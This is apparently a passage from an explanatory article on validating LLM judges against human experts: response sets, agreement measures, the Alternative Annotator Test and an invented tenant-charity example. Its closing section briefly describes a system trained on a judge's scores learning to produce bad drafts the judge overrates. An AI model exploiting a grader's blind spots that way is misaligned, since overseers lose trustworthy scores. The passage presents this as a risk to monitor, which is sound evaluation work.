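An evaluator can't infer the response sets from forced choices alone. If 40% of people choose Yes and 60% choose No, everyone who chose Yes presumably accepts Yes, but anywhere from none to all of the others might accept it too. The share who accept Yes could therefore be anything from 40% to 100%. More raters would improve the estimate of $O$ but would not narrow this range. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices determine the response sets only when the task is *fully specified*, meaning that each possible response set has its own option,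 such as Yes, No and Both.

Forced choices can also make conflict and indifference look the same. Suppose ten experts split five to five. If each accepts only their own answer, either verdict will be unacceptable to half of them. If all ten accept both answers and chose one at random, either verdict will satisfy everyone. Response sets distinguish the two cases, because each answer appears in 50% of the sets when the experts conflict and 100% when they are indifferent. They don't distinguish conflict from careless mistakes, since an expert who misreads an item may also mark just one answer.

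### Hard labels, soft labels and multi-label vectors

Evaluators can summarise an item's ratings in several ways. A *hard label* is the most common forced choice. A *soft label* gives the share of raters who chose each option, so it shows whether the vote was close. A *multi-label vector* gives the share of raters who included each option in their response set. These shares can add up to more than 100% because each rater can accept several options.

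The following table adds a second judge to the example. Judge A is the judge described above. Judge B accepts only Yes 40% of the time, only No 60% of the time, and never both.

| | People | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard label | No | Yes | No |
| Soft label (Yes, No) | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 |
| Multi-label vector (Yes, No) | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7, 0.7 | 0.4, 0.6 |

Judge B matches people perfectly on the hard and soft labels, while Judge A matches them perfectly on the multi-label vector. Suppose a website removes every comment that at least half of people could reasonably call toxic. It should remove this one, because 70% of people accept Yes. Judge A would remove it, but a company that chose its judge by ordinary agreement would choose Judge B, whose figure is 40%, and leave the comment up.

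Hard and soft labels can also favour different judges. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the first of two chatbot answers, 30% prefer the second and 10% call a tie. One judge, run repeatedly, gives these verdicts 80%, 10% and 10% of the time, and another gives them 40%, 50% and 10% of the time. Only the 80% judge has the same most common verdict as people. But with $h_k$ and $j_k$ for the shares of people and of the judge's runs that choose option $k$, a common measure of the distance between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

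$$D(h\,\|\,j)=\sum_k h_k\ln\frac{h_k}{j_k}.$$

A lower KL divergence means a better match. The 80% judge gets 0.16 and the other judge 0.09, so the judge that picked the less popular answer now looks better. This is because KL divergence heavily penalises the 80% judge for rarely choosing an answer that 30% of people preferred.

Guerdan and colleagues show that two measures of agreement can rank judges in opposite orders unless a better score on one guarantees a better score on the other. An evaluator therefore has to decide which kind of agreement matters for the intended use before picking the judge with the highest score.

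Response sets are not always the better choice, because they leave out how strongly a rater prefers one reasonable answer to another. If most people who accept both answers lean towards No because they find it more plausible, a developer who wants the judge to give the single most plausible answer may prefer Judge B. Asking raters for both their response set and their favourite option would record which answer they lean towards, but it would take more work.

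### Adding rater mistakes

The equation $O=F\theta$ assumes that raters always mark the options they really consider reasonable. To allow for mistakes, Guerdan and colleagues introduce $\theta^*$, the distribution of response sets that raters would give consistently if they worked carefully. An error matrix $E$ turns it into the sets they actually mark:

$$\theta=E\theta^*,\qquad O=FE\theta^*.$$

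In the toxicity example, suppose a quarter of the people who would accept both answers overlook the hostile reading and mark only No. The share who mark only No rises from 30% to 40%, and the share who mark both falls from 40% to 30%. Yes now appears in 60% of response sets instead of 70%, and 37.5% of people choose it when forced to pick one answer, instead of 40%. Collecting response sets removes the effect of $F$ but not of $E$, so evaluators still need attention checks or repeated ratings.

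In simulations with 50 artificial judges, raters' mistakes generally affected the ranking of judges less than forcing raters to pick one rating did. This makes sense because all the judges are scored against the same flawed ratings. But the artificial judges departed from the human ratings at random, while a real judge may make the same mistakes as people and so look better than it is. Raters' mistakes can also bias an estimate of how many outputs are toxic, especially when most of the mistakes are in the same direction.

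### How much the choice of judge changes

Guerdan and colleagues tested the framework on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. The tasks included rating the toxicity of online comments, the quality of summaries and whether one sentence follows from another. The models, which included GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old. Each judge rated each item ten times as a forced choice and ten times with response sets.

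Guerdan and colleagues measured how raters resolve indeterminacy with $\beta$, the probability that a rater who chose the negative option would also accept the positive one. In the toxicity example, 60% of people choose No and half of these also accept Yes, so $\beta$ is 0.5. For the judge it is 0.25. When real judges rated the fluency of summaries, $\beta$ varied widely, from 0.10 to 0.53, so they can't all resolve indeterminacy as people do.

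The team then picked the best judge by each agreement measure and checked how well it would do two tasks. In *content filtering*, the judge decides which outputs to allow, and its score is the share of its decisions that match people's. In *prevalence estimation*, the judge estimates how many outputs have some property, and its error is the difference from the estimate based on human ratings. A judge can be good at prevalence estimation but bad at filtering. If 30 of 100 outputs are toxic and the judge misses ten of them but flags ten that aren't toxic, it makes 20 wrong filtering decisions, but its estimate of 30% is correct.

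Judges chosen with standard forced-choice measures performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen with response sets. The figure was 34% in the early version, which tested five models on one real dataset. In an example from Guerdan and colleagues, the best judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, but the forced-choice method ranked it fourth. For fluency, one forced-choice measure ranked GPT-3.5 Turbo above Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

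The standard method often did less harm than in these worst cases and examples. On one of the tasks of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the same judge ranked best on a forced-choice measure and on the measure of prevalence error. When $\beta$ for people was below about 0.2 to 0.3, the best forced-choice measure did nearly as well as response sets. In the simulations, the measures also performed similarly when people and judges tended to resolve indeterminacy in the same direction.

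The main weakness of the experiments is that nobody collected response sets from people. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the team constructed the human response sets by assuming different values of $\beta$, within the range it had measured for the judges. With $O_+$ for the share of people who chose the positive option, the share who accept it is

$$O_+ + \beta\,(1-O_+).$$

The team used the same $\beta$ for every item within a task, which is probably unrealistic. With a $\beta$ of 0.3, a comment that everyone called harmless would count as one that 30% of people could reasonably call toxic. Real raters probably accept both answers much more often for borderline comments than for obviously harmless ones.

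The design of the comparison also favours response sets, because the team used them to define the correct filtering decisions and prevalence. The results won't convince someone who thinks forced choices are the right standard. The study does show that standard validation can lead to a bad choice of judge if people and judges resolve indeterminacy differently. How often this happens with real experts is still unknown. Most of the datasets were not specific to expert work, and the team deliberately sampled toxicity comments on which raters had disagreed.

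### Recommendations and their costs

Guerdan and colleagues recommend fully specifying the task where possible, for example by adding a "Maybe" option and telling raters to use it whenever both Yes and No are reasonable. In their simulations, collecting one rating per item on a fully specified task led to as good a choice of judge as collecting three per item on an underspecified one. The instructions need to be clear, because raters might otherwise choose "Maybe" when they don't know the answer rather than when they find both answers reasonable.

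If the task can't be fully specified, they recommend collecting response sets and comparing multi-label vectors by their mean squared error. Computing this measure takes almost no extra work, but collecting the ratings may take more. For a yes-or-no question, marking both answers may be quicker than struggling to choose one, but with many options, raters have to consider each one separately. A five-point scale has 31 possible response sets, too many to estimate from a handful of raters, so for the summaries the team reduced the scale to two options. The framework doesn't cover continuous scores.

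An evaluator who already has forced-choice ratings can still use them. Guerdan and colleagues suggest collecting about 100 pairs, each with one rater's forced choice and response set for the same item, and using them to estimate the response sets for the rest. In their experiments, this worked almost as well as knowing the true relation between forced choices and response sets. But the method assumes that this relation is the same for every item. The human data were constructed to make that true, so the method might work less well with real people.

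A sample of 100 also leaves some uncertainty. If 60 of the raters chose No and half of them also accepted Yes, the 95% interval for $\beta$ would be roughly 0.37 to 0.63. For the comment in the example, the estimated share of people who accept Yes would be between 62% and 78%. This is precise enough to tell whether the share is above a cutoff of 50%, but not a cutoff of 70%.

Evaluators who can't collect response sets can compare soft labels instead of majority votes, though it is less clear which measure they should use. The paper favours the KL divergence from people to the judge, while its software notes recommend the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a related measure that treats the two distributions symmetrically. Evaluators can also try several plausible values of $\beta$ and check whether the same judge ranks first each time.

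Accepting several answers can also make a test too easy. A simple measure, *coverage*, is the share of verdicts that are in the set of reasonable answers. If each item has two possible answers, and both are reasonable on 40% of items but only one on the rest, a judge that flips a coin will average 70% coverage (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5). An evaluator should therefore report how well random guessing would do, or look separately at the items with only one reasonable answer.

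Someone also has to choose the cutoff for calling an item positive. If 70% of people could reasonably call a comment toxic, a website with a cutoff of 50% removes it and one with a cutoff of 80% keeps it. A service for children might choose 20% and remove a comment even if most people see nothing wrong with it. A political forum might choose a much higher cutoff to protect debate. The right cutoff depends on how bad it is to remove a harmless comment compared with leaving up a toxic one, so human ratings can't determine it.

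Response sets don't determine whose standard the judge should follow either. The psychiatrists who disagreed about disclaimers might still have disagreed if they could have marked several ratings. One might have accepted a 4 or a 5 for a reply without a disclaimer, and another only a 1 or a 2. Their response sets would show that they had no rating in common, which single scores would not, but an evaluator would still have to choose between their standards.

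### Can a judge predict how people will divide?

When experts disagree, a judge can still have a definite target if its task is to predict how their ratings will split. For example, it could estimate that 70% of psychiatrists would accept a reply. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) uses the distribution of human labels as its target, unlike methods that try to recover one hidden correct label.

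Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, tested how well language models predict disagreement among human annotators on hate speech, emotions in online posts and preferences between chatbot answers. They used two measures because a prediction can do well on one and badly on the other. The first is the correlation between predicted and actual variance, which for a yes-or-no label is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of people who say yes. The second is the average gap between the predicted and actual shares.

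Suppose 40% of people call one post hateful and 50% call another hateful, and a model predicts 10% and 20%. The model correctly ranks the second post as more contested, but it greatly underestimates the disagreement about both. If it predicts 80% for a post that only 20% call hateful, it gets the variance exactly right but the majority opinion wrong. Predicting the variance is enough if a judge only has to flag contested items for human review, but a judge that replaces a panel has to predict the actual shares.

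How the model was asked made a large difference. Ni and colleagues either asked a model what proportion of people would give a label, or asked it ten times for the most likely label and counted the answers. Asking for the proportion gave a smaller gap in 92.5% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, and in 98.3% on items where people were closely divided. The spread of repeated answers mostly reflects how consistent the model is, which may have little to do with how much people disagree. If an evaluator ran the small Qwen model ten times, for example, nearly every comparison would look uncontroversial, because that model almost always repeated its verdict on MT-Bench.

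Repeated answers usually predicted the majority label better, though, so an evaluator may need one prompt for the verdict and another for the expected disagreement.

Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models built from the same base models. The reasoning models had been trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. They had a smaller gap in 62% of comparisons on randomly chosen items, but in only 18% on closely divided items, where making them reason for longer gave no reliable improvement. Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step did help, which suggests that reasoning itself isn't the problem. Training on problems with a single right answer may teach a model to settle on one answer even when people disagree. All the models were from the DeepSeek-R1 generation, so current reasoning models may behave differently.

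Giving the models five examples of how people's ratings had split did not reliably help either. It reduced the gap in 80% of comparisons for hate speech, but increased it in all of them for chatbot preferences. An evaluator therefore can't assume a method that works for one kind of disagreement will work for another.

*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026) asked models and three human annotators about the legal philosophy in court opinions and dissents, and allowed the models to answer "Unknown/Hard to Say". The models were less certain on questions where the annotators agreed less. Most disagreements between models and people came from a model giving no definite answer rather than an opposite one. This uncertainty could help an evaluator find contested items, but it doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

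Combining several models doesn't solve the problem, because they tend to choose the same label. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* measured the share of its nine-judge panel's votes that would have to change to match the distribution of the 100 human labels. The average was 0.192 for the third of items on which people agreed most, and 0.345 for the third on which they agreed least. Part of the increase comes from having only nine votes. If people divide 50/30/20, nine randomly chosen people will miss that distribution by about 0.18 on average, compared with about 0.09 if people divide 90/8/2. But 0.345 is well above 0.18, so the judges reproduced disagreement much less accurately than nine people would have.

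Training a judge to use more of the scale may not help either. Mukherjee and colleagues found that training made judges' scores vary more widely but did not make them agree with people's scores. A judge's scores can vary as much as people's do even if it gives the high and low scores to the wrong answers.

*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes recent studies as finding only partial alignment between model and human disagreement. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compares models' and people's distributions on 2,000 texts and reaches the conclusion in its title. In the dataset it draws on, all annotators chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of texts, so a method that handles only unanimous cases would be of little use.

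That dataset has only three to five annotators per text, and a panel this small can be unanimous by chance. When that happens, a judge that correctly predicts an even split will look less accurate than one that confidently picks the panel's answer. Testing whether a judge can predict disagreement therefore takes many more human ratings per item, at least for a sample of the items, than testing whether it can match a majority.

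## How to examine a domain before relying on a judge

A small panel of experts can't show how a whole profession would divide, but it can show whether a judge would have anything definite to match. Finding out takes a few rounds of rating before anyone tests the judge:

1. State the decision that the scores will serve.
2. Settle whose judgement counts, and whether anyone could observe an outcome instead.
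3. Have several experts rate the same sample independently, and have each of them rate some items twice.
4. Compare each expert's consistency with the agreement between experts.
5. Have the experts discuss the items they disagreed about.
6. Revise the criteria or add missing context.
7. Have the experts rate fresh items.
8. Test the judge on each criterion separately.

### The decision and the people

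The decision the judge will inform comes first because a judge can be good enough for one use and nearly useless for another. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had a judge pick the best of four chatbot answers to each of 5,000 prompts. The judge's scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but its picks achieved only 21% of the improvement over random picks that perfect picks would have achieved. Much of the correlation came from differences between prompts, which don't help the judge choose between answers to the same prompt.

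A company that wants to use a judge to choose between drafts needs experts to rate several drafts for the same request. If the judge will block bad drafts, the sample needs to include enough of them, and the company has to decide whether it is worse to let a bad draft through or to block a good one. In Google's guide for developers, for example, the judge is meant to catch every toxic slogan, even if it also flags some harmless ones. When the judge checks whether a design suits the brand, both mistakes are treated as equally bad.

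Consider a charity whose chatbot drafts replies to tenants' questions about eviction, repairs and deposits. (The charity and all its figures are invented.) Lawyers read every draft before it goes out, and the charity wants to know whether an AI judge could approve some drafts without them. It chooses four pass-or-fail criteria:

- *Deadline*: the draft gives the correct legal deadline for the tenant's next step.
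- *Clarity*: a worried tenant could follow it.
- *Completeness*: it contains everything the tenant needs.
- *Firmness*: it takes the right line with the landlord.

Housing lawyers are the obvious people to judge completeness, and they can look up deadlines in the statute. They may be poor judges of what a tenant can follow, but the charity could observe an outcome by asking tenants to read a draft and explain what they should do next. No outcome can determine how firm a draft should be, because one tenant may want compensation and another may want to stay on good terms with the landlord.

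### Independent ratings

Four housing lawyers rate the same 120 drafts without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's. Three weeks later, each rates 40 of these drafts again, mixed with new ones so that the repeats are hard to spot. A shorter gap would save time, but lawyers who remember their first ratings will look more consistent than they are.

Hiding the judge's verdicts from the experts matters too. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), the person checking the judge agreed with it at a kappa of 0.83, which the paper treats as an upper bound because that person could see the judge's verdicts. Google's guide suggests saving time by having experts correct first labels written by a language model. But experts who all start from the same model's labels may agree more with each other as well as with the judge, and their ratings then can't be used to check either kind of agreement.

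### Comparing experts with themselves and with each other

If two experts share a view and differ only through slips, each should agree with the other about as often as with their own earlier ratings. If each has a different but stable view, they will agree with themselves much more than with each other. The attenuation formula, rearranged, estimates how closely their stable views correlate:

$$r_{\text{views}}=\frac{\kappa_{\text{between}}}{\sqrt{\kappa_A\,\kappa_B}},$$

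where $\kappa_A$ and $\kappa_B$ are the two experts' kappas with their own earlier ratings. The formula works for pass-or-fail ratings if the experts pass similar shares of the drafts, because kappa then equals the correlation, and if their slips are unrelated.

The charity's first round gives these averages (invented figures).

| Criterion | Kappa, same lawyer twice | Kappa, two lawyers | Estimated correlation of stable views |
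|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| Clarity | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Completeness | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Firmness | 0.84 | 0.30 | 0.36 |

The figures in the last column are rough. With 40 repeats per lawyer, the true self-agreement on clarity could be from about 0.2 to 0.5. That uncertainty alone means the correlation of views could be from about 0.6 to 1. The same calculation for firmness gives a correlation of about 0.3 to 0.4, so the difference between the two criteria is probably real.

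The average kappa between lawyers is 0.46, which many researchers would call moderate, but none of the four criteria has a kappa close to it. Reporting only the average for the domain would have hidden this variation.

### What each result supports

On deadlines, each lawyer is consistent and the lawyers agree with each other, so the judge has a definite target. If its ratings differ much from theirs, noise in the lawyers' ratings is unlikely to be the cause. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) makes the same argument about two AI judges, because its nine human raters had an average correlation of 0.967 with each other. The charity can also compare some of the lawyers' ratings with the statute, in case the lawyers share a mistake. If the judge then catches enough wrong deadlines, the lawyers can stop checking for them.

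The lawyers contradict themselves on clarity. They may well share a view, but one rating is a poor measure of it, and by the Spearman–Brown formula, a reliability of 0.8 would require about nine lawyers per draft. A judge could still help compare two versions of the chatbot over hundreds of drafts, because random errors largely cancel out. It shouldn't be used to reject individual drafts, because the lawyers' ratings couldn't show whether a rejection was right. It would be better to test the drafts on tenants.

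*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes using the judge to supplement human raters when estimating averages over many drafts. The judge rates every draft, people rate a subsample, and the evaluator uses the subsample to correct the judge's errors. As a simplified example, suppose the judge passes 80% of all drafts. In a random subsample, it passes 78% and people pass 70%, a gap of 8 points, so the corrected estimate for all drafts is 80 − 8 = 72%. The paper recommends collecting more human ratings for the kinds of evaluation where the judge predicts human ratings poorly.

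Each lawyer judges completeness consistently, but they disagree with each other. When they discuss the disputed drafts, they find that two of them fail any draft that doesn't list the documents a tenant should keep, while the other two had never thought of it. They then write a short list of required points for each kind of question. On 120 new drafts, their kappa is 0.78, up from 0.36.

The judge now only has to find the listed points in a draft. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* recommends that experts choose the essential pieces of information, which it calls "nuggets", and that a language model do the matching, which people find tedious. Chrome for Developers' *Set up a basic judge model (part 1)* similarly advises against asking a judge whether a slogan is "good" without defining the word. The charity's judge can take over checking drafts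 but not writing the lists, and a draft that passes may still lack something important that nobody listed.

On firmness, the lawyers are just as consistent, but discussion doesn't resolve their disagreement. Two want every draft to assert the tenant's full rights, while the others think this can damage the landlord's goodwill toward the tenant. Their kappa on the fresh drafts is 0.32, almost the same as before. The first-round results had looked similar for firmness and completeness, and the difference became clear only after the discussion and the fresh ratings.

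The charity can adopt one approach as its policy, or have the judge report which approach a draft takes and let a lawyer choose. If the judge approved drafts for having "the right firmness", it would be applying one pair of lawyers' view over the other's. So the charity can't yet send drafts out unread. But if the judge passes its own test, the lawyers could stop checking deadlines and required points and spend their time on the rest.

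### Testing the judge

A judge's agreement with people can also vary between criteria. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026) tested a judge of meeting summaries on 741 items. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other on completeness, but less well on conciseness and faithfulness. Where the two human raters agreed and the judge differed, the judge was too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. That leniency would matter more than the judge's kappa to a charity that wants to block bad drafts.

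Google's guide recommends a final test on 15 to 20 fresh samples, which is too few to measure the judge's errors. If four of 20 drafts are bad and the judge catches all four, its true detection rate could still be as low as 40%.

For a fair human benchmark, the evaluator also needs to compare the judge and a human expert with the same reference. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), changing only the reference, from individual people to their majority vote, raised the models' alpha by 0.08 on average.

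### The Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, built such a benchmark into a yes-or-no test of whether a judge can replace a human rater. They recommend at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The test works as follows:

1. Leave out one expert.
2. For each item, measure how closely the judge matches the remaining experts, and how closely the left-out expert does. For labels, this is the share of the remaining experts who gave the same label. For scores, it depends on the distance from their scores.
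3. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the left-out expert, $\rho^{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which the expert does at least as well as the judge, $\rho^{\text{expert}}$. Ties count towards both.
4. Test whether $\rho^{\text{judge}}$ is significantly greater than $\rho^{\text{expert}}-\varepsilon$. The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the judge's lower cost.
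5. Repeat this for every expert, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts.

Calderon and colleagues suggest an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters such as trained students, and 0.1 for crowd workers. The allowance is larger for experts because their time costs more.

Suppose the judge does at least as well as one lawyer on 85 of 100 drafts, and the lawyer does at least as well as the judge on 90. They tie on 75, so the judge is closer to the other lawyers on 10 drafts and the lawyer is closer on 15. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 to allow for the judge's much lower cost, the judge has to be significantly above 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Its 0.85 is high enough, so it counts as beating the lawyer even though it does slightly worse.

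Calderon and colleagues ran the test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The table shows how many models passed when the prompt contained no examples. Two datasets include images, which only four of the models could process.

| Task | Raters | Agreement between raters | Models that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Star ratings of restaurant reviews | crowd workers | correlation 0.67 | 6 of 6 |
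| Sentiment in restaurant reviews | crowd workers | kappa 0.74 | 5 of 6 |
| Framing of climate news | skilled | kappa 0.57 | 5 of 6 |
| Features of skin lesions | skilled | correlation 0.77 | 2 of 4 |
| Quality of prompts | skilled | correlation 0.41 | 2 of 6 |
| Emotional support for queer youth | experts | kappa 0.53 | 2 of 6 |
| Relations between words | crowd workers | kappa 0.26 | 2 of 6 |
| Descriptions of abstract shapes | crowd workers | text similarity 0.28 | 1 of 4 |
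| MT-Bench comparisons | experts | kappa 0.49 | 0 of 6 |
| SummEval summaries | experts | correlation 0.74 | 0 of 6 |

In total, the models passed in 25 of 56 attempts, but in only two of the 18 attempts against experts, despite the larger allowance. When the prompt included examples, two models also passed on SummEval, leaving MT-Bench as the only dataset where no model passed. This may be partly because each MT-Bench expert had rated only about 82 items, so the test could easily have failed a judge that deserved to pass.

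Results also varied within datasets. On skin lesions, all the models passed for colour features but struggled with shape features, such as asymmetry.

Other researchers now use the test to justify their judges. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) applied it to two judging tasks, each with 50 items, three graduate students and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.15. One judge beat two of the students and the other beat all three.

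### Passing when experts disagree

A judge can pass this test because the experts are weak competition. Take three experts and a yes-or-no question with both answers equally common, and let the judge flip a coin. When all three experts agree, the coin loses to the left-out expert half the time and ties otherwise. When they split two to one, leaving out one of the majority always produces a tie, and leaving out the dissenter lets the coin win half the time. If the experts are unanimous on a share $u$ of the items, the coin trails them on average by

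$$\frac{u}{2}-\frac{1-u}{6}=\frac{\kappa}{2},$$

where $\kappa$ is the agreement between experts. If they are unanimous on 55% of items, for example, kappa is 0.4 and the coin trails by 0.2.

With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.2 and enough items, a judge that flipped a coin would therefore pass if three equally reliable experts agreed at a kappa below 0.4. With only 100 items, it would usually pass only if kappa were about 0.1 or lower. An $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 lowers the limit from 0.4 to 0.2. Calderon and colleagues recommend an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 or less when agreement is low, and ask researchers to always report agreement between raters.

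The calculation is the same whether experts disagree through carelessness or because they apply different standards. The charity's lawyers agree at about 0.3 on firmness, so a judge could pass there even if the lawyers have no shared idea of how firm to be.

Disagreement can also make the test harder to pass, because inconsistent experts add noise to every comparison. Calderon and colleagues warn of both effects, and which one is stronger depends partly on the number of items. A good judge may fail the test if the sample is small, while the allowance can help a poor judge pass if the sample is large.

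The SummEval results fit the idea that disagreement among experts can help a judge pass. Most models passed for relevance, where the experts agreed least, and failed for consistency and fluency. But skewed ratings could also explain this. The experts gave 89% of summaries a 5 for consistency, while most models did so only about 30% of the time. Mistral 7B, which also gave mostly 5s, passed for consistency even though its overall correlation with the experts was just 0.12. A judge like that could pass and still miss most of the inconsistent summaries.

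### The human-range test

Han and colleagues tested judges in a different way. They first required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average of three human ratings, which 36 of their 54 models reached. They then calculated

$$z=\frac{\kappa_{\text{judge}}-\mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}},$$

where $\kappa_{\text{judge}}$ is the judge's average kappa with the three people, and $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of the kappas between people. They called a judge human-like if $z$ was between −1 and 1.

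This second step is easier to pass when some pairs of experts agree much more than others, because $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ is then large. Suppose two experts share a standard and have a kappa of 0.80, while a third has a kappa of only 0.20 with each of them. The mean is 0.40 and the standard deviation is 0.28, so a judge with a kappa anywhere between 0.12 and 0.68 counts as human-like. If all three pairs instead had kappas between 0.79 and 0.81, a judge at 0.78 would fail.

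The correlation requirement largely prevents this. If the ratings of any two people correlate at less than about 0.37, even a perfect judge should not reach a correlation of 0.80 with the average of three people's ratings. The full procedure is therefore hard to pass where experts disagree a lot, and a team that used only the $z$-score would lose that protection. But the requirement doesn't test whether the target is well defined, because even a badly divided panel can have a reliable average.

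### How many items need more than one rater

Expert time is expensive, so teams often have one person rate most of the sample and a second person rate part of it. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), one expert labelled 320 chatbot responses and another independently labelled 100 of them. On one of the hardest criteria, kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the human labels and 0.54 between the two experts. The paper suggests that the distinction is difficult rather than that the judge is at fault. That is plausible, but with 100 shared responses the experts' true kappa could be around 0.15 higher or lower.

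One expert rating per item is enough to measure how often a judge agrees with an expert, but measuring how often experts agree with each other requires items rated by at least two of them. With few such items, the estimate is imprecise. If 5% of 500 items have a second rating, only 25 items can be used to compare experts. If the true kappa is 0.6 and the labels are equally common, the estimated kappa would typically fall between 0.3 and 0.9. The range narrows to 0.44–0.76 with 100 shared items and to 0.52–0.68 with 400.

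The same people don't have to rate every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Alternative Annotator Test to datasets in which different people rate different items, as long as each item has at least three ratings. The test repeatedly draws three human ratings per item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after. By default, the judge passes if the replacement raises disagreement by clearly less than 10%. In simulations, it made little difference whether each person rated one item or all of them, and about 100 items were often enough.

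In the main experiment, which included recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6, judges passed in 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset, or 95 when each used its best prompting method. On an image dataset that also had known correct labels, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence that the test works when there is a right answer and people mostly know it.

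When human agreement is very low, a judge that gives random labels can pass the test. In the simulations, this happened only when agreement was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend an agreement of at least 0.2 before using the test. This threshold does not protect against judges that favor one group of raters. When the simulated raters belonged to two groups with different standards, a judge that followed the larger group usually passed.

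Real ratings of chatbot safety show a similar problem. Four models passed when compared with the whole pool of raters, but only one passed in all 13 demographic groups. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

The AltRA-Test also doesn't use information about who gave which rating, so it can't show whether the same people dissent every time. To find that out, a team needs at least a few experts who each rate many of the same items, as the charity's lawyers did.

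### Google's audit guidance

*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a three-part audit that Google outlined in October 2026. A team first runs the judge several times on the same outputs. If the scores vary widely, the rubric may be too ambiguous. The team then measures how often the judge agrees with human experts, correcting for chance. Finally, the team uses several judges, with a separate one for each criterion and at least two different models for the same output.

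These are sensible checks of a judge, but Lagonsin's account includes no check of whether the experts agree with each other. In the charity's first round, these checks would probably have shown a low kappa between the judge and the lawyers on clarity, completeness and firmness. The charity might then have spent weeks rewriting the judge's prompts, when it needed to test drafts on tenants, list the required points and decide on a policy.

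Google's developer guide includes the missing step, and even advises checking that the task isn't too easy when kappa between experts is above 0.8. But when agreement is low, it recommends continuing to revise the rubric, as if better wording could settle every dispute. The charity's lawyers might never reach the guide's threshold of 0.61 on firmness, or might reach it only by writing one pair's view into the rubric.

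### When to repeat the examination

Google's guide recommends realigning the judge whenever the model behind it changes or the application gains substantially different features. A model change takes less work than new features do. If the charity switches to a newer judge model, it can reuse the lawyers' ratings and only has to repeat the final test. It should repeat the test even if the new model is stronger in general, because that model may be stricter or more lenient than the old one.

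If the chatbot starts to answer questions about welfare benefits, the charity has to consult the lawyers again. The lists of required points don't cover benefit claims, and the lawyers' agreement about deadlines in housing law is little evidence of how much they would agree about these claims. A new chatbot model can also raise new questions about old topics. For example, if it begins to offer tenants a choice of strategies, the lawyers may disagree about whether that is helpful or confusing.

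A judge needs the most frequent checks when developers use its scores to train the system it grades. Training makes high-scoring drafts more common, including bad drafts that the judge overrates. An error that affected one draft in a hundred during validation could become routine, and the judge's scores would rise as the error spread. The University of New Hampshire page describes a related failure, in which a judge gives a system high scores because they share the same blind spots.

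The original sample can't reveal such a change, because it contains only drafts from before the training. The charity would have to take new drafts at each stage of training, mix them with older ones and have the lawyers rate them all without knowing which are new. If the judge's scores go up and the lawyers' ratings don't, the charity should stop training on those scores until it finds out why.
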